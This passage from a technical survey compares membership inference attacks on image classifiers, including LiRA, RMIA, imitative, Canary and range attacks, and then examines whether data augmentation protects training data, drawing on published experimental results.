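| Attack | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.001% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
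|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One classifier for all examples (Shokri) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| A loss threshold per example (Sablayrolles) | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Outliers only (Long) | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% | 27.6% |

LiRA's balanced accuracy is only 4.4 points higher than that of a loss threshold, which takes one query and no shadow models. But at an FPR of 0.1%, with 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, LiRA identifies about 2,100 members and wrongly flags 25 non-members, while the loss threshold identifies almost no members. The outliers-only attack has the lowest balanced accuracy in the table, but it identifies more members at this FPR than any attack except LiRA.

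Carlini and colleagues then started with the loss threshold and added the components of LiRA one at a time. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, with each column adding one component to those on its left.

| What the attacker compares the loss with | Plain loss | + rescaling | + normal curves | + augmented copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all images | 0.0% | 0.1% | – | 0.1% |
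| Models that did not train on the image | 1.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 7.1% |
| Models that did and models that did not | 1.7% | 1.9% | 5.6% | 8.4% |

The top row stays at chance. LiRA catches 5.6% of members with a single query and 8.4% when it also queries augmented copies. The order in which the components are added matters. On CIFAR-100, rescaling alone lowered the share of members caught by the two-sided attack from 7.4% to 2.8%, and adding the normal curves then raised it to 24.1%.

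This comparison did not include the label-only attacks or the moments attack of Yu and colleagues. The closest test is the top row, which combines several copies with one threshold, as the mean-loss attack does. The moments attack also applies one rule to all images, so it probably has the same weakness, though it might do slightly better than 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks work at low false-positive rates, and the older ones did poorly when Li and colleagues later tested them.

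In the LiRA paper, Carlini and colleagues also showed that the train–test gap is a poor guide to vulnerability. They found pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with the same gap, one of them 100 times more vulnerable than the other at an FPR of 0.1%. When they added 1,000 deliberately mislabelled pictures to the training data, these were much easier to detect than ordinary members, because a model gives the wrong label high confidence only if it has memorised the picture.

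### How often an accusation is right

LiRA's precision, like any attack's, falls as members become rarer. Suppose an attacker runs LiRA on 10,000 people and it performs as well as it does on CIFAR-10, with a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%. If half of them are members, LiRA flags 420 members and five non-members, so its precision is about 99%. If only 100 are members, it flags about eight members and ten non-members, and its precision is about 46%.

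A stricter threshold can restore the precision. At an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA's TPR is 2.2%, which gives a precision of 96% when 1% of the candidates are members. The attacker then finds only about two of the 100 members, but can be fairly sure of both. In their critical review of published attacks, Jebreel and colleagues propose calling an attack reliable only if its precision is at least 95% when 10% of the candidates are members. By the same formula, LiRA's precision in that case is 90% at the looser threshold and 99.6% at the stricter one.

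This assumes the attacker can find the stricter threshold. Carlini and colleagues computed their thresholds from the target's members and non-members, but a real attacker doesn't know which examples are members.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the attacker loses this advantage and the developer trains more carefully. The researchers trained 256 models for each set-up and attacked each in turn, using the other 255 as shadow models. They set the threshold to the median of the thresholds that would have suited those 255. Like Carlini and colleagues, they ran LiRA with 18 augmented queries per image.

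The experiments compared three ways of training on CIFAR-10. The baseline followed the original LiRA experiments. The regularised version added rotations, colour changes, CutMix (which pastes part of one training image into another), dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) and a stronger penalty on large weights. The third version kept these additions but started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. The table gives the online attack's results with the threshold set for a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%.

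| Training | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | TPR | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.6% | 71 | 10.2% | 92% | 51% |
| Regularised | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.8% | 73% | 22% |
| Regularised and pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.6% | 37% | 5% |

The extra regularisation cut the attack's TPR by almost three quarters without lowering the network's accuracy. The baseline had a train–test gap of only about six points, but its loss was 71 times higher on test images than on training images because its confidence was close to 100% on nearly every training image. Across 41 training configurations, the attack's success rose with this loss ratio, and models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. Computing the ratio takes very little compute, so a developer can check it before running any attack.

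The pattern held on other data. These results use optimistic thresholds, chosen on the target model itself. On CIFAR-100, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 15.8% to 3.1% with regularisation, and to 2.4% with both regularisation and pretraining. On a German traffic sign dataset, where the baseline network was 98.7% accurate, LiRA caught only 0.27% of members before any extra regularisation.

For the pretrained network, the attack tested only whether CIFAR-10 images were in the fine-tuning data. The result does not measure what the fine-tuned network reveals about the ImageNet images used for pretraining, so it is not evidence that pretraining data is protected.

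Regularisation also changed which version of LiRA worked best. The usual version, which estimates a separate standard deviation for each image, caught 2.7% of members of the regularised CIFAR-10 networks at an FPR of 0.1% with the optimistic thresholds. A version that uses one standard deviation for all images caught 3.5%, so an audit that ran only the usual version would have understated the leak.

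The effect of the threshold was clearest at the strictest setting, an FPR of 0.001%. Each network had about 25,000 non-members, so this FPR allows only 0.25 false positives, which in practice means none. A threshold chosen on the target itself must therefore be higher than every non-member's score, and the measured precision is automatically 100%, however rare members are. When the thresholds came from the shadow models and 1% of the examples were members, average precision was 95% for the baseline networks, 67% for the regularised ones and 49% for the pretrained ones.

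The results for the regularised networks varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points around the 67%. This is partly because a single false positive can change precision sharply. The attack caught about 56 members per network at this setting. When 1% of candidates are members, its precision is 100% if it flags no non-members and 36% if it flags just one. An attacker looking at a single target cannot tell which case applies.

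Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure 12 times on regularised CIFAR-10 networks, changing only the random seeds. At an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one repetition but only 367 in all 12. At an FPR of 0.1%, it flagged 18,132 in at least one and 2,748 in all 12. LiRA's ranking of the images was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between repetitions. They recommend using LiRA to rank examples by risk, not to pick out a small fixed set of vulnerable ones.

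Which records are exposed can change from one training run to another. This matters a lot to a developer who wants to protect the most exposed records before training the final model. It matters less to the people in the data, because a record that the deployed model exposes is still exposed even if another training run would have exposed somebody else's. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also note that this instability does not make a fixed model safe.

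The re-evaluation weakens the claim that LiRA threatens any well-trained model, but it does not strengthen the case for attacks that use one threshold for every example. On all three kinds of CIFAR-10 network, a single global threshold identified about 0.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, no better than guessing. The baseline results also show that LiRA still works with realistic thresholds and rare members, and that most of its drop in performance came from how the networks were trained.

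### Calibration with a handful of models

LiRA needs many shadow models because it estimates means and standard deviations for every example. Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed an attack, RMIA, that asks for much less. For a candidate x, the attacker divides the target's confidence in the correct class by the average confidence that the shadow models give the same example:

r(x) = (target's confidence on x) / (average shadow-model confidence on x).

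The attacker computes the same ratio for many other records z from the population, which the target probably did not train on. The candidate's score is the share of these records for which r(x)/r(z) is at least γ. The attacker chooses γ, usually 1 or slightly more. If γ = 1 and the candidate scores 0.99, about 1% of non-members would score at least that high, so the attacker can roughly predict the false-positive rate without any membership labels for the target.

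An easily classified picture of an aeroplane that gets a confidence of 0.99 from both the target and the shadow models has a ratio of 1, which is higher than only a few of the other records' ratios. An unusual picture that gets 0.97 from the target and an average of 0.60 from the shadow models has a ratio of about 1.6. The attacker compares this with the other records' ratios to judge whether it is unusually high for this target. LiRA does not make this comparison, which Zarifzadeh and colleagues consider its main weakness.

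The average should include models that trained on the candidate and models that did not. When the attacker has only models that did not, RMIA estimates the confidence of the others by moving the known confidence part of the way towards 1. For example, if models that did not train on the picture give a confidence of 0.60, RMIA might estimate 0.88 for models that did, giving an average of 0.74 and a ratio of 1.3.

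Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with 92.4% test accuracy. Each cell gives the AUC, then the TPR at 0.01% FPR.

| Shadow models | RMIA, offline | LiRA, offline | LiRA, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.686, 1.2% | 0.532, 0.5% | – |
| 2 | 0.701, 1.7% | 0.544, 0.7% | 0.640, 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.710, 2.9% | 0.546, 1.0% | 0.670, 1.4% |
| 127 offline, 254 online | 0.717, 4.2% | 0.552, 1.4% | 0.720, 3.4% |

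With one shadow model, RMIA reaches most of the AUC that LiRA reaches with 254. Extra models still help at low false positive rates, where RMIA's TPR more than triples as the number of models increases from one to 127. These figures apparently include 18 augmented queries per image, because RMIA's AUC was 0.692 in a separate test with a single query and 254 models.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues gave RMIA an advantage that a real attacker wouldn't have, because by default they used all of the target's non-members as comparison records. An outsider would have to use other records from the same population, a few of which might be members. The number of records matters less, as 2,500 gave almost the same AUC as 25,000. On ImageNet, RMIA with one shadow model had an AUC of 0.722, but at an FPR of 0.01% it identified only 0.06% of members, which is six times the rate from guessing but still very few.

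### Imitating the target

Ordinary shadow models are trained without using the target model. Two networks trained in the same way can give quite different confidences on the same image, so LiRA needs many shadow models to average out this variation. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, reduce the variation by training the shadow models to copy the target.

The attacker queries the target on their own data, then trains a model to reproduce the target's confidences on those examples, with extra weight on the correct class and the most likely wrong class. This model imitates how the target treats non-members. The attacker then copies it and trains the copy for 20 more passes on a small set of examples with their true labels, so that the copy imitates how the target treats members. Ten such pairs of models are enough for the attack.

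To test a candidate, the attacker computes a rescaled confidence s from the target, the average s_out from the non-member imitations and the average s_in from the member imitations. The score is

Λ = (s − s_out)² − (s − s_in)²,

which is positive when the target's answer is closer to the member imitations. If s is 5, s_out is 3 and s_in is 6, the score is 4 − 1 = 3. When the attacker trains before knowing the candidates, s_in comes from other examples of the same class, so only s_out is specific to the candidate.

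On a CIFAR-10 network, the offline imitative attack identified 3.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Offline LiRA identified 0.9% with 256 shadow models, and RMIA identified 0.8%. When the imitations could also train on the candidates, the figures were 3.6% for the imitative attack, 2.6% for LiRA and 0.6% for RMIA. In the offline test, the imitative attack took 6.7 hours on one GPU, and LiRA took 142 hours. The imitative attack's balanced accuracy was 61.1%, only slightly higher than the loss threshold's 60.0%.

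These results conflict with those of Zarifzadeh and colleagues, who found that RMIA performed at least as well as LiRA at low false-positive rates, even with 254 models. The two papers use different networks and data splits, and in both the new attack performs best. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues cite other work in which LiRA beats RMIA once the attacker can train more than 128 shadow models. The ranking among the calibrated attacks is therefore uncertain, but in all of these papers they catch more members at low false-positive rates than a single loss threshold does.

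To imitate the target, the attacker must also query it on their whole dataset before testing any example, which the provider might notice. The imitations work only against that target, whereas one set of ordinary shadow models can be used against every model trained in the same way.

In *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2025) still use shadow models but train them with less computation. They build one large network with several interchangeable blocks in each layer, and each route through the blocks acts as a separate shadow model. Four layers with four blocks each would give 256 routes. They fix which training examples each route learns from and penalise routes for giving similar answers. They report that attacks using these routes do about as well as attacks using independently trained models, with much less computation for training. They also tried a simpler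 shortcut, making extra shadow models by deleting random weights from trained ones. It did not work well because the extra models were either too different from the target or too similar to each other.

### What each attack needs

The table compares the requirements of the main kinds of attack. "Similar data" means data from the same population as the target's training data.

| Attack | Data | Knowledge of the training | Models trained | Queries per example | Outputs seen |
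|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss or moments over copies | Known members and non-members, or similar data | Alterations the developer used | 0 or 1 | k (3 to 10 in the tests above) | Confidence in the correct class |
| Labels on shifted or rotated copies | Similar data | Architecture and procedure | 1 | 3 to 9 | Label |
| Labels on noisy copies, or boundary distance | Similar data, or random images | Architecture and procedure, or nothing | 0 or 1 | About 100 to 12,500 | Label |
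| Shokri's classifier | Similar data | Kind of model | Several | 1 | All confidences |
| LiRA, online | Similar data and the candidates | Approximate architecture and alterations | 16 to 256 | 1, or 18 with copies | All confidences |
| LiRA, offline | Similar data | Approximate architecture and alterations | 32 to 128 | 1, or 18 with copies | All confidences |
| RMIA, offline | Similar data, some of it for comparison | Approximate architecture and alterations | 1 to 127 | 1, or 18 with copies | Confidence in the correct class |
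| Imitative attack | Similar data, all of it sent to the target | Approximate architecture | 10 pairs per target | 1, after querying all the data | All confidences |

LiRA does not need exact knowledge of how the target was trained. Carlini and colleagues got the same results when the shadow models' data did not overlap with the target's, though the TPR fell when the data came from a different source. Using a slightly different architecture for the shadow models made little difference. Against a public CIFAR-10 network with 34 layers, LiRA caught about 5% of members with matching shadow models and 4% with mismatched ones. Guessing the developer's augmentation correctly mattered more than guessing the architecture or the optimiser.

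A CIFAR-10 network takes about six minutes to train, so LiRA's 256 models take about 26 hours. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues needed 29 hours with their equipment. But the attacker trains the models only once and can use them to test every image in the collection. For 50,000 candidates, that is less than two seconds of training per image, plus one query to the target. A boundary-distance attack that sends 2,500 queries per image would need 125 million queries to test them all. At the price of $0.10 per thousand that Choquette-Choo and colleagues quote, those queries would cost $12,500, compared with $5 for single-query LiRA.

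The comparison reverses for an attacker with only one or two candidates. A few thousand queries cost less than a dollar, and 26 hours of training seems excessive for one answer. LiRA can also get close to the best results with only 16 models if the attacker estimates one standard deviation for all examples instead of one for each, which cuts training to about an hour and a half.

In their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues grade an attack as high-cost if it trains two or more additional models. They argue that an attacker who must match the developer's training effort is unrealistic, and cite the GDPR's test of which means someone is reasonably likely to use. This objection is good when the target is a large model that took months to train, but weak for a small medical classifier, since an insurer could easily afford a day or two on one GPU.

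RMIA weakens the objection further because it works with a single shadow model, as many as Choquette-Choo and colleagues use to tune their shifted-copy attack. An attacker who can see scores and is going to train one model anyway should probably use it to estimate how difficult each example is, rather than to set one threshold for all of them. Attacks that rely on augmented copies alone are still more practical when the attacker can't train a comparable model, or when the service returns only labels and there are few examples to test.

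## Using augmented copies inside shadow-model attacks

LiRA identifies more members when the attacker also queries augmented copies of each image. The extra queries take little compute, since the attacker has already trained the shadow models and only has to run them a few more times. Combining the answers is harder. Carlini and colleagues do it as follows.

1. The attacker makes k augmented copies of the candidate, using the alterations that the developer probably used in training.
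2. The attacker queries every shadow model on every copy and rescales each confidence to φ, so that each model produces a list of k numbers.
3. The attacker fits one k-dimensional normal distribution to the lists from models that trained on the candidate and another to the lists from models that did not. Both distributions are spherical, which means that each copy has its own mean, but all the copies share one standard deviation and vary independently of one another.
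4. The attacker queries the target on the same k copies and divides the density of its list under the "in" distribution by the density under the "out" distribution.

The fit treats the copies as independent, so the density of a list is the product of the densities of its entries, and the logarithm of the list's ratio is the sum of the logarithms of the k separate ratios.

Here is an invented example with four copies. Suppose that models trained on the photograph give every copy an average φ of 6, models not trained on it give 4, and the standard deviation is 2 in both cases. A copy on which the target scores x then contributes

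(6 − 4) × (x − 5) / 2² = (x − 5)/2

to the logarithm of the ratio. If the target scores 5.5, 6.1, 5.9 and 6.4, the contributions are 0.25, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.70. They add up to 1.95, so the ratio is e^1.95, or about 7. Even the highest-scoring copy would have given a ratio of only about 2 on its own.

A ratio of 7 is probably too high, because copies of one photograph are not independent. If chance in training makes a model unusually confident about a picture, the model will usually be confident about the same picture shifted by two pixels, so adding four high scores may count the same chance effect four times. If every pair of copies has a correlation of ρ, the sum of the log ratios should be 1.95/(1 + 3ρ). The ratio is then 2.2 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.8 for a correlation of 0.8.

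Correlation between copies matters less for ranking examples than for interpreting the ratio. If the copies of every image were equally correlated, all the sums would shrink by the same factor, and the attack would catch the same members at any given FPR. The ranking suffers only when the correlation varies between images. For example, a symmetrical object looks almost the same after mirroring, so its score counts nearly twice. But an attacker who reads the ratio as odds can badly misjudge the chance of membership. If 10% of candidates are members, a ratio of 7 implies a 44% chance of membership, while a ratio of 2.2 implies only 20%.

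### How many copies are worth sending

The CIFAR-10 networks trained on images that could be mirrored and shifted by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 possible versions of each image. Carlini and colleagues measured LiRA's true-positive rate when it queried different numbers of these versions.

| Queries per image | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|
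| 1 (original) | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| 2 (with the mirror image) | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 18 (mirror image and shifts) | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| 162 (all versions) | 8.4% | 2.2% |

The mirror image alone provides two thirds of the gain at an FPR of 0.1%, and going beyond 18 queries adds nothing. A likely reason is that the answers are correlated, so the answer on one more shifted copy is mostly predictable from the others. The copies gave a smaller proportional gain on CIFAR-100, where they raised the TPR from 24.1% to 27.6% for the online attack and from 18.9% to 22.3% for the offline one.

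RMIA, the attack that compares a candidate's confidence ratio with those of other records, combines copies by majority vote. The candidate beats a comparison record if more than half of its copies have ratios that exceed the record's by the required factor, and the candidate's score is still the share of records it beats. Eighteen agreeing copies count the same as ten, so the vote, unlike LiRA's sum, doesn't count correlated evidence repeatedly.

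Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with up to 50 queries per image. Each cell gives the AUC followed by the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%. The offline attacks used 127 shadow models, and the online attack used 254.

| Queries per image | RMIA, offline | LiRA, online | LiRA, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.687, 2.4% | 0.689, 1.8% | 0.561, 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.711, 3.6% | 0.713, 2.8% | 0.558, 1.2% |
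| 18 | 0.717, 4.2% | 0.720, 3.4% | 0.552, 1.4% |
| 50 | 0.720, 4.4% | 0.723, 3.5% | 0.550, 1.5% |

The pattern matches LiRA's own results, where most of the gain comes from the second query and very little comes after the eighteenth. Oddly, offline LiRA's TPR triples while its AUC slips towards chance. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also describe a fourfold improvement in offline RMIA's TPR at zero FPR between 1 and 50 queries, but their figures rise from 1.73% to 3.22%, a little less than double.

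### Averaging, and a dispute about why copies help

He, Yang and colleagues (2024) combine copies more simply in *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* Their attack, RAPID, averages the target model's loss over the copies and uses the average wherever it would otherwise use a single loss. They found that four queries give most of the benefit.

The RAPID paper claims that averaging works as well as fitting spherical normal distributions. Its evidence is that RAPID beats offline LiRA at every number of queries tested, but the two attacks also differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test. The claim is still mathematically plausible. In the invented example above, the sum of the contributions depends only on the average of the four scores, so LiRA's more elaborate fit uses no information that the average lacks. An attacker could correct the overcounting by averaging φ over the copies for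 each shadow model and fitting one-dimensional distributions to those averages, because the measured spread of the averages already reflects how strongly the copies' scores move together.

RAPID's main advantage over offline LiRA comes from using the raw loss as well as the loss calibrated against shadow models, rather than from augmented copies. Per-example calibration can flag an example on which the target does badly, as long as other models do worse. Suppose a non-member has a loss of 3 on the target and an average loss of 5 on the shadow models. The difference of 2 looks like strong evidence of membership, but a loss of 3 means the target gives the correct class only 5% confidence, which would be strange for a picture it had trained on. RAPID feeds both losses to a small neural network, which learns to discount such cases.

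On a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, RAPID identified 5.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1% with four reference models and one shadow model, while offline LiRA identified 2.2% with 128 models. When He and colleagues applied RAPID's treatment to offline LiRA's scores, its TPR rose to 4.5% and its AUC rose from 0.534 to 0.775. Online LiRA identified 11.9% of members at the same FPR, slightly more than the 10.9% identified by a version of RAPID with 64 reference models.

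He and colleagues disagree with Carlini and colleagues about why copies help. The usual explanation is that the developer trained on the copies, so each one gives its own evidence of membership. He and colleagues think that copies mostly average out noise. A trained network's loss on a single image is partly due to chance, and querying several versions of the image gives a steadier estimate. They argue that if each copy gave separate and equally important evidence, the gains from adding copies would not level off so soon.

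That argument is weak, because the benefit of correlated traces of membership would level off too. Yu and colleagues' earlier results favour the usual account, since copies helped their attack much more on networks trained with augmentation than on networks trained without it. But their attack used one threshold for all images, and noise in a single image's loss matters much more to an attack that compares that loss with a carefully estimated expected value. Both explanations are probably partly right for calibrated attacks.

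### Guessing the wrong augmentation

An attacker who has to guess how the developer augmented the training images uses the guess twice, first to train the shadow models and then to choose which altered copies to query. Carlini and colleagues tested this on wide ResNets trained with no augmentation, with mirroring, with mirroring and shifts, or with mirroring, shifts and cutout. They ran LiRA with 64 shadow models for each combination of the developer's choice and the attacker's guess, and it did best when the guess was right.

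This can happen when the shadow models overfit more than the target. In another invented example, the developer trains the target with shifts, so that members typically get a φ of 6 and non-members 4, with a standard deviation of 2. An attacker who trains shadow models without augmentation finds that they memorise more and give members an average of 9. If the target gives a member a score of 6, the correct comparison produces a ratio of 1.6, which is mild evidence of membership. The attacker's comparison produces 0.5, because 6 is closer to the 4 expected of a non-member than to 9. Changing the threshold could correct an error that was the same for every image, but the error varies because some images are much easier to memorise than others.

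The attack can also suffer if its altered copies don't match those used in training. Tao and Shokri (2024), in *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, tested an image classifier on mirrored versions of the images instead of the originals, and the attack's AUC fell by 20%. A model that never trained on mirrored images may treat one almost as a new image. A sensible precaution for an outsider is to keep the original among the queries and add only the most common alterations. An auditor who works for the developer can avoid the problem by taking the alterations from the training code.

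### Designing the queries

*Canary in a Coalmine* (Wen, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) points out that the longer a model trains, the more alike its answers to different versions of an image become. Querying several versions may therefore reveal little more than querying one, even when the versions exactly match those used in training. The paper proposes computing the queries instead of drawing them from a list of standard alterations.

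Their attack, Canary, starts with the same shadow models as LiRA. For a candidate x with label y, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

average over "in" models of −log(p) + average over "out" models of −log(1 − p),

where p is a model's confidence in y when it sees x′. The first term is small if the models that trained on x classify x′ correctly, and the second is small if the other models do not. The attacker computes how each pixel affects the total, adjusts the pixels a little and repeats this 40 times. This requires the gradients of the shadow models, which the attacker owns, and only scores from the target. In practice, Wen and colleagues got better results by replacing both terms with the raw score that each network computes for the class before converting it to a confidence.

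The attacker's search can overfit the shadow models, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers to adjust and the attacker has at most a few hundred shadow models to fit them to. Wen and colleagues easily found images that separated the shadow models perfectly, but models left out of the search answered them more or less at random, as the target would. To prevent this, they used only a couple of randomly chosen shadow models at each step and let no pixel value change by more than 2 (presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255). With a looser limit, the total on the shadow models kept improving while the attack on the target got worse.

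The attacker makes ten such images and averages their scores. Averaging helps only if the images have different errors, because each image exploits some quirks of the shadow models that the target doesn't share. The formula doesn't reward variety, but each search uses a random choice of shadow models and starting point, so the searches reach different solutions. Adding more images kept improving the attack. Random changes of the same size did not help, and LiRA's AUC stayed at 0.743 and its TPR at 17.9%.

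Wen and colleagues compared Canary with LiRA using 64 shadow models and ten queries per image for both. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Data | LiRA, online | Canary, online | LiRA, offline | Canary, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.8% | 22.0% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.9% | 56.8% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| MNIST | 4.0% | 5.2% | 2.7% | 3.1% |

The offline version has no models that trained on the candidate, so the attacker uses only the second term and looks for a change that makes the shadow models fail. The attacker hopes that a model trained on the original will resist the change. The label-only attack OSLO uses the same idea with labels instead of confidences. The offline version raised the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.554 to 0.615.

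The gains depend on the network. In the online attack on CIFAR-10, the TPR rose by 4.1 points on a wide ResNet but by less than half a point on VGG and ConvMixer networks. Wen and colleagues think this is because some architectures learn nearly the same decision boundary from one training run to the next, so a query designed on shadow models transfers better to the target. The offline attack's success also depends on which quantity the attacker optimises, and only two of the six they tried gave a higher TPR than offline LiRA.

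Later, He and colleagues tested the offline version on VGG16 networks at the stricter FPR of 0.1%, and it did worse than offline LiRA on three of four image datasets. On CIFAR-10 it caught 1.7% of members, compared with 2.2% for LiRA, although its AUC was higher. LiRA had twice as many shadow models in that test, but the result still suggests that designed queries improve the average ranking more than they help identify members with confidence. They also take longer to make. Wen and colleagues needed 2.4 seconds per image for ten queries, compared with 0.6 seconds for LiRA, not counting the shadow models. Queries for text or tables are harder to design this way because a word or a yes-or-no entry can't change by a small amount.

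*LeakBoost*, from 2026, goes further from the original image and requires access to the target's internals. The attacker starts from random noise and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same internal activations in the target as the candidate does. The loss being minimised is

sum over chosen layers of (weight) × (distance between the activations for the synthetic image and for the candidate).

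This process doesn't use the candidate's label. The result can look like noise to a person, so it isn't an augmented copy in the usual sense, but it serves the same purpose. The attacker passes it to an existing white-box attack in place of the candidate. This worked best with GLiR, which needs no shadow models and tests whether the gradient an example produces looks more like the gradients of members or those of fresh examples.

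On CIFAR images, the substitution raised the AUC from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88. Matching deeper layers, with few steps and a low learning rate, worked best. The improvement was concentrated in attacks that use gradients. These large gains apply to a developer or auditor who holds the model, or to an attacker who has stolen it, but not necessarily to someone using a prediction service.

### When a copy counts as a member

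All these attacks use altered copies to test whether the original was in the training set. If the developer trained on a photograph but not its mirror image, the mirror image is a non-member by the standard definition, and an attack that flags it has produced a false positive. This distinction makes little sense to the person in the photograph, who would object to the use of either version. Tao and Shokri therefore test instead whether the training set contains any example within a given range.

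A range is defined by a centre x, a distance measure d and a radius r, and it includes every x′ with d(x′, x) ≤ r. In the range version of the game, the challenger flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a range that contains a training example or one that contains none. The distance measure should reflect what is private about the data, so it varies between datasets.

| Data | What the attacker has | "Member" is correct if the training set contains |
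|---|---|---|
| Shopping records (Purchase) | A record with some entries missing | A record that matches every known entry |
| Celebrity photographs (CelebA) | Photographs of a person | Any photograph of that person |
| CIFAR-10 | An image | Any altered version of the image |
| News sentences (AG News) | A sentence | A sentence that differs in at most eight words |

To attack a range, Tao and Shokri sample points from it, score each one with an ordinary attack such as LiRA or RMIA, and average some of the scores. Taking the highest score instead would be right if the sample included the actual training example and the scores were reliable, but usually neither is true. For real photographs, they drop the lowest scores, which probably come from pictures that resemble nothing in the training set. For artificial alterations, they drop the highest, because strange inputs often get high scores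 by mistake. On CIFAR-10, they apply up to ten alterations and keep the lowest 40% of scores.

They compared this with scoring the centre of the range alone, in tests where the attacker never had the training example itself. With RMIA as the underlying attack, using the range raised the AUC by 0.054 on celebrity photographs, 0.026 on shopping records, 0.021 on CIFAR-10 and 0.012 on news sentences. The results at low FPRs were mixed. On CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 1%, the TPR rose from 1.0% to 1.4% with RMIA but fell from 2.1% to 1.5% with LiRA, all close to the 1% expected from guessing. The method ranks ranges a little better on average but doesn't yet support confident claims that a particular range contains a training example.

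Error rates from the standard game and the range game are not comparable, because a positive answer means something different in each. If an attack flags a second portrait of someone whose first portrait was in the training set, that is a false positive in the standard game and a true positive in the range game, even though the model's answers are identical. A range is also more likely than a single example to contain a member, which raises precision for any given TPR and FPR but makes a "yes" less specific. If the range is wide enough, the correct answer is always "yes" and reveals nothing. A wide range is also harder to attack, because the attacker's few samples are less likely to land near the training example.

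The neighbourhood-comparison attack on language models treats slightly reworded copies of the news sentences as non-members. The range attack instead counts a high membership score on one of those copies as evidence that the developer trained on something close to it.

The celebrity experiment comes closest to what a person would want to know. Tao and Shokri took photographs of about 5,000 people and trained networks on half of each person's photographs to predict facial attributes, such as whether someone is smiling. The attacker had only the other half. The networks never received anyone's name, but people with more photographs in the training set were generally easier to detect.

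## Whether training with augmentation protects the training data

Training with augmentation reduces overfitting, so the model's answers on members and non-members become more alike, which should weaken attacks. But the model also learns altered copies of each member, which can help an attacker who queries it with similar copies. Published results differ on the net effect. In some experiments augmentation made the model easier to attack, and in one it made the model about a hundred times harder to attack.

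### A network trained on every shift

The clearest evidence that augmentation can expose members comes from Choquette-Choo and colleagues, who trained networks on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, either without augmentation or with shifts of up to five pixels. With five-pixel shifts, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and the train–test gap shrank. As expected, the score attack and the boundary-distance attack became less accurate, but the attack on shifted copies became more accurate. It was more accurate against the five-pixel network than the score attack was against the network trained without augmentation, so the network that generalised better also leaked more.

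An example with partly invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose both networks classify all their training pictures correctly. The gap attack's accuracy then falls from 75.2% to 70.7% when the developer trains with shifts. Now suppose the attacker calls a picture a member only if the network correctly classifies the original and all 20 copies shifted by a total of five pixels. Members still pass, because the network has fitted their copies too. A non-member passes only if the network classifies all 21 versions correctly. If only 35% of non-members passed, the attack would be 82.5% accurate.

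The real experiment favoured the attacker. The network trained on every shift of every picture in each pass through the data, whereas developers usually draw one random alteration per picture. Choquette-Choo and colleagues chose this set-up to measure the largest possible leak, which occurs when the attacker queries exactly the copies used in training. The attack was strongest when the attacker guessed the size of the shifts correctly. The CIFAR-10 network also had a test accuracy of only 58.7%, far below what a developer would deploy.

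Choquette-Choo and colleagues then tried a more ordinary recipe, taken from FixMatch, which trains a CIFAR-10 network to 96% accuracy. It uses random flips, random shifts of up to four pixels, cutout and a penalty on large weights. They trained on only part of CIFAR-10, which left some networks visibly overfitted. The attacker queried 1,000 randomly altered copies of each picture and saw only labels. When the networks had been trained with augmentation, this attack matched or beat the score attack. Even the gap attack became more accurate, because augmentation raised training accuracy more than test accuracy.

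These results show that altered copies carry membership information that a score attack on the original misses. Yu and colleagues found the same using scores. Their moments attack was more accurate against each CIFAR-10 network trained with altered copies than against the same network trained without them. However, both groups gave the attacker the alterations the developer had used in training, and both measured average accuracy.

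### Lower accuracy even for an attacker with copies

He, Li and colleagues (2022) concluded in *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* that augmentation was the best defence they tested. They compared nine attacks on four types of image network, each trained on 10,000 pictures. They trained some networks without augmentation, some with random crops and mirror flips, and some with RandAugment, which applies two randomly chosen strong alterations to each picture. On CIFAR-10, average test accuracy rose from 69.3% without augmentation to 84.1% with crops and flips and 85.2% with RandAugment. The best attack's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 66.9% and 59.9%, respectively.

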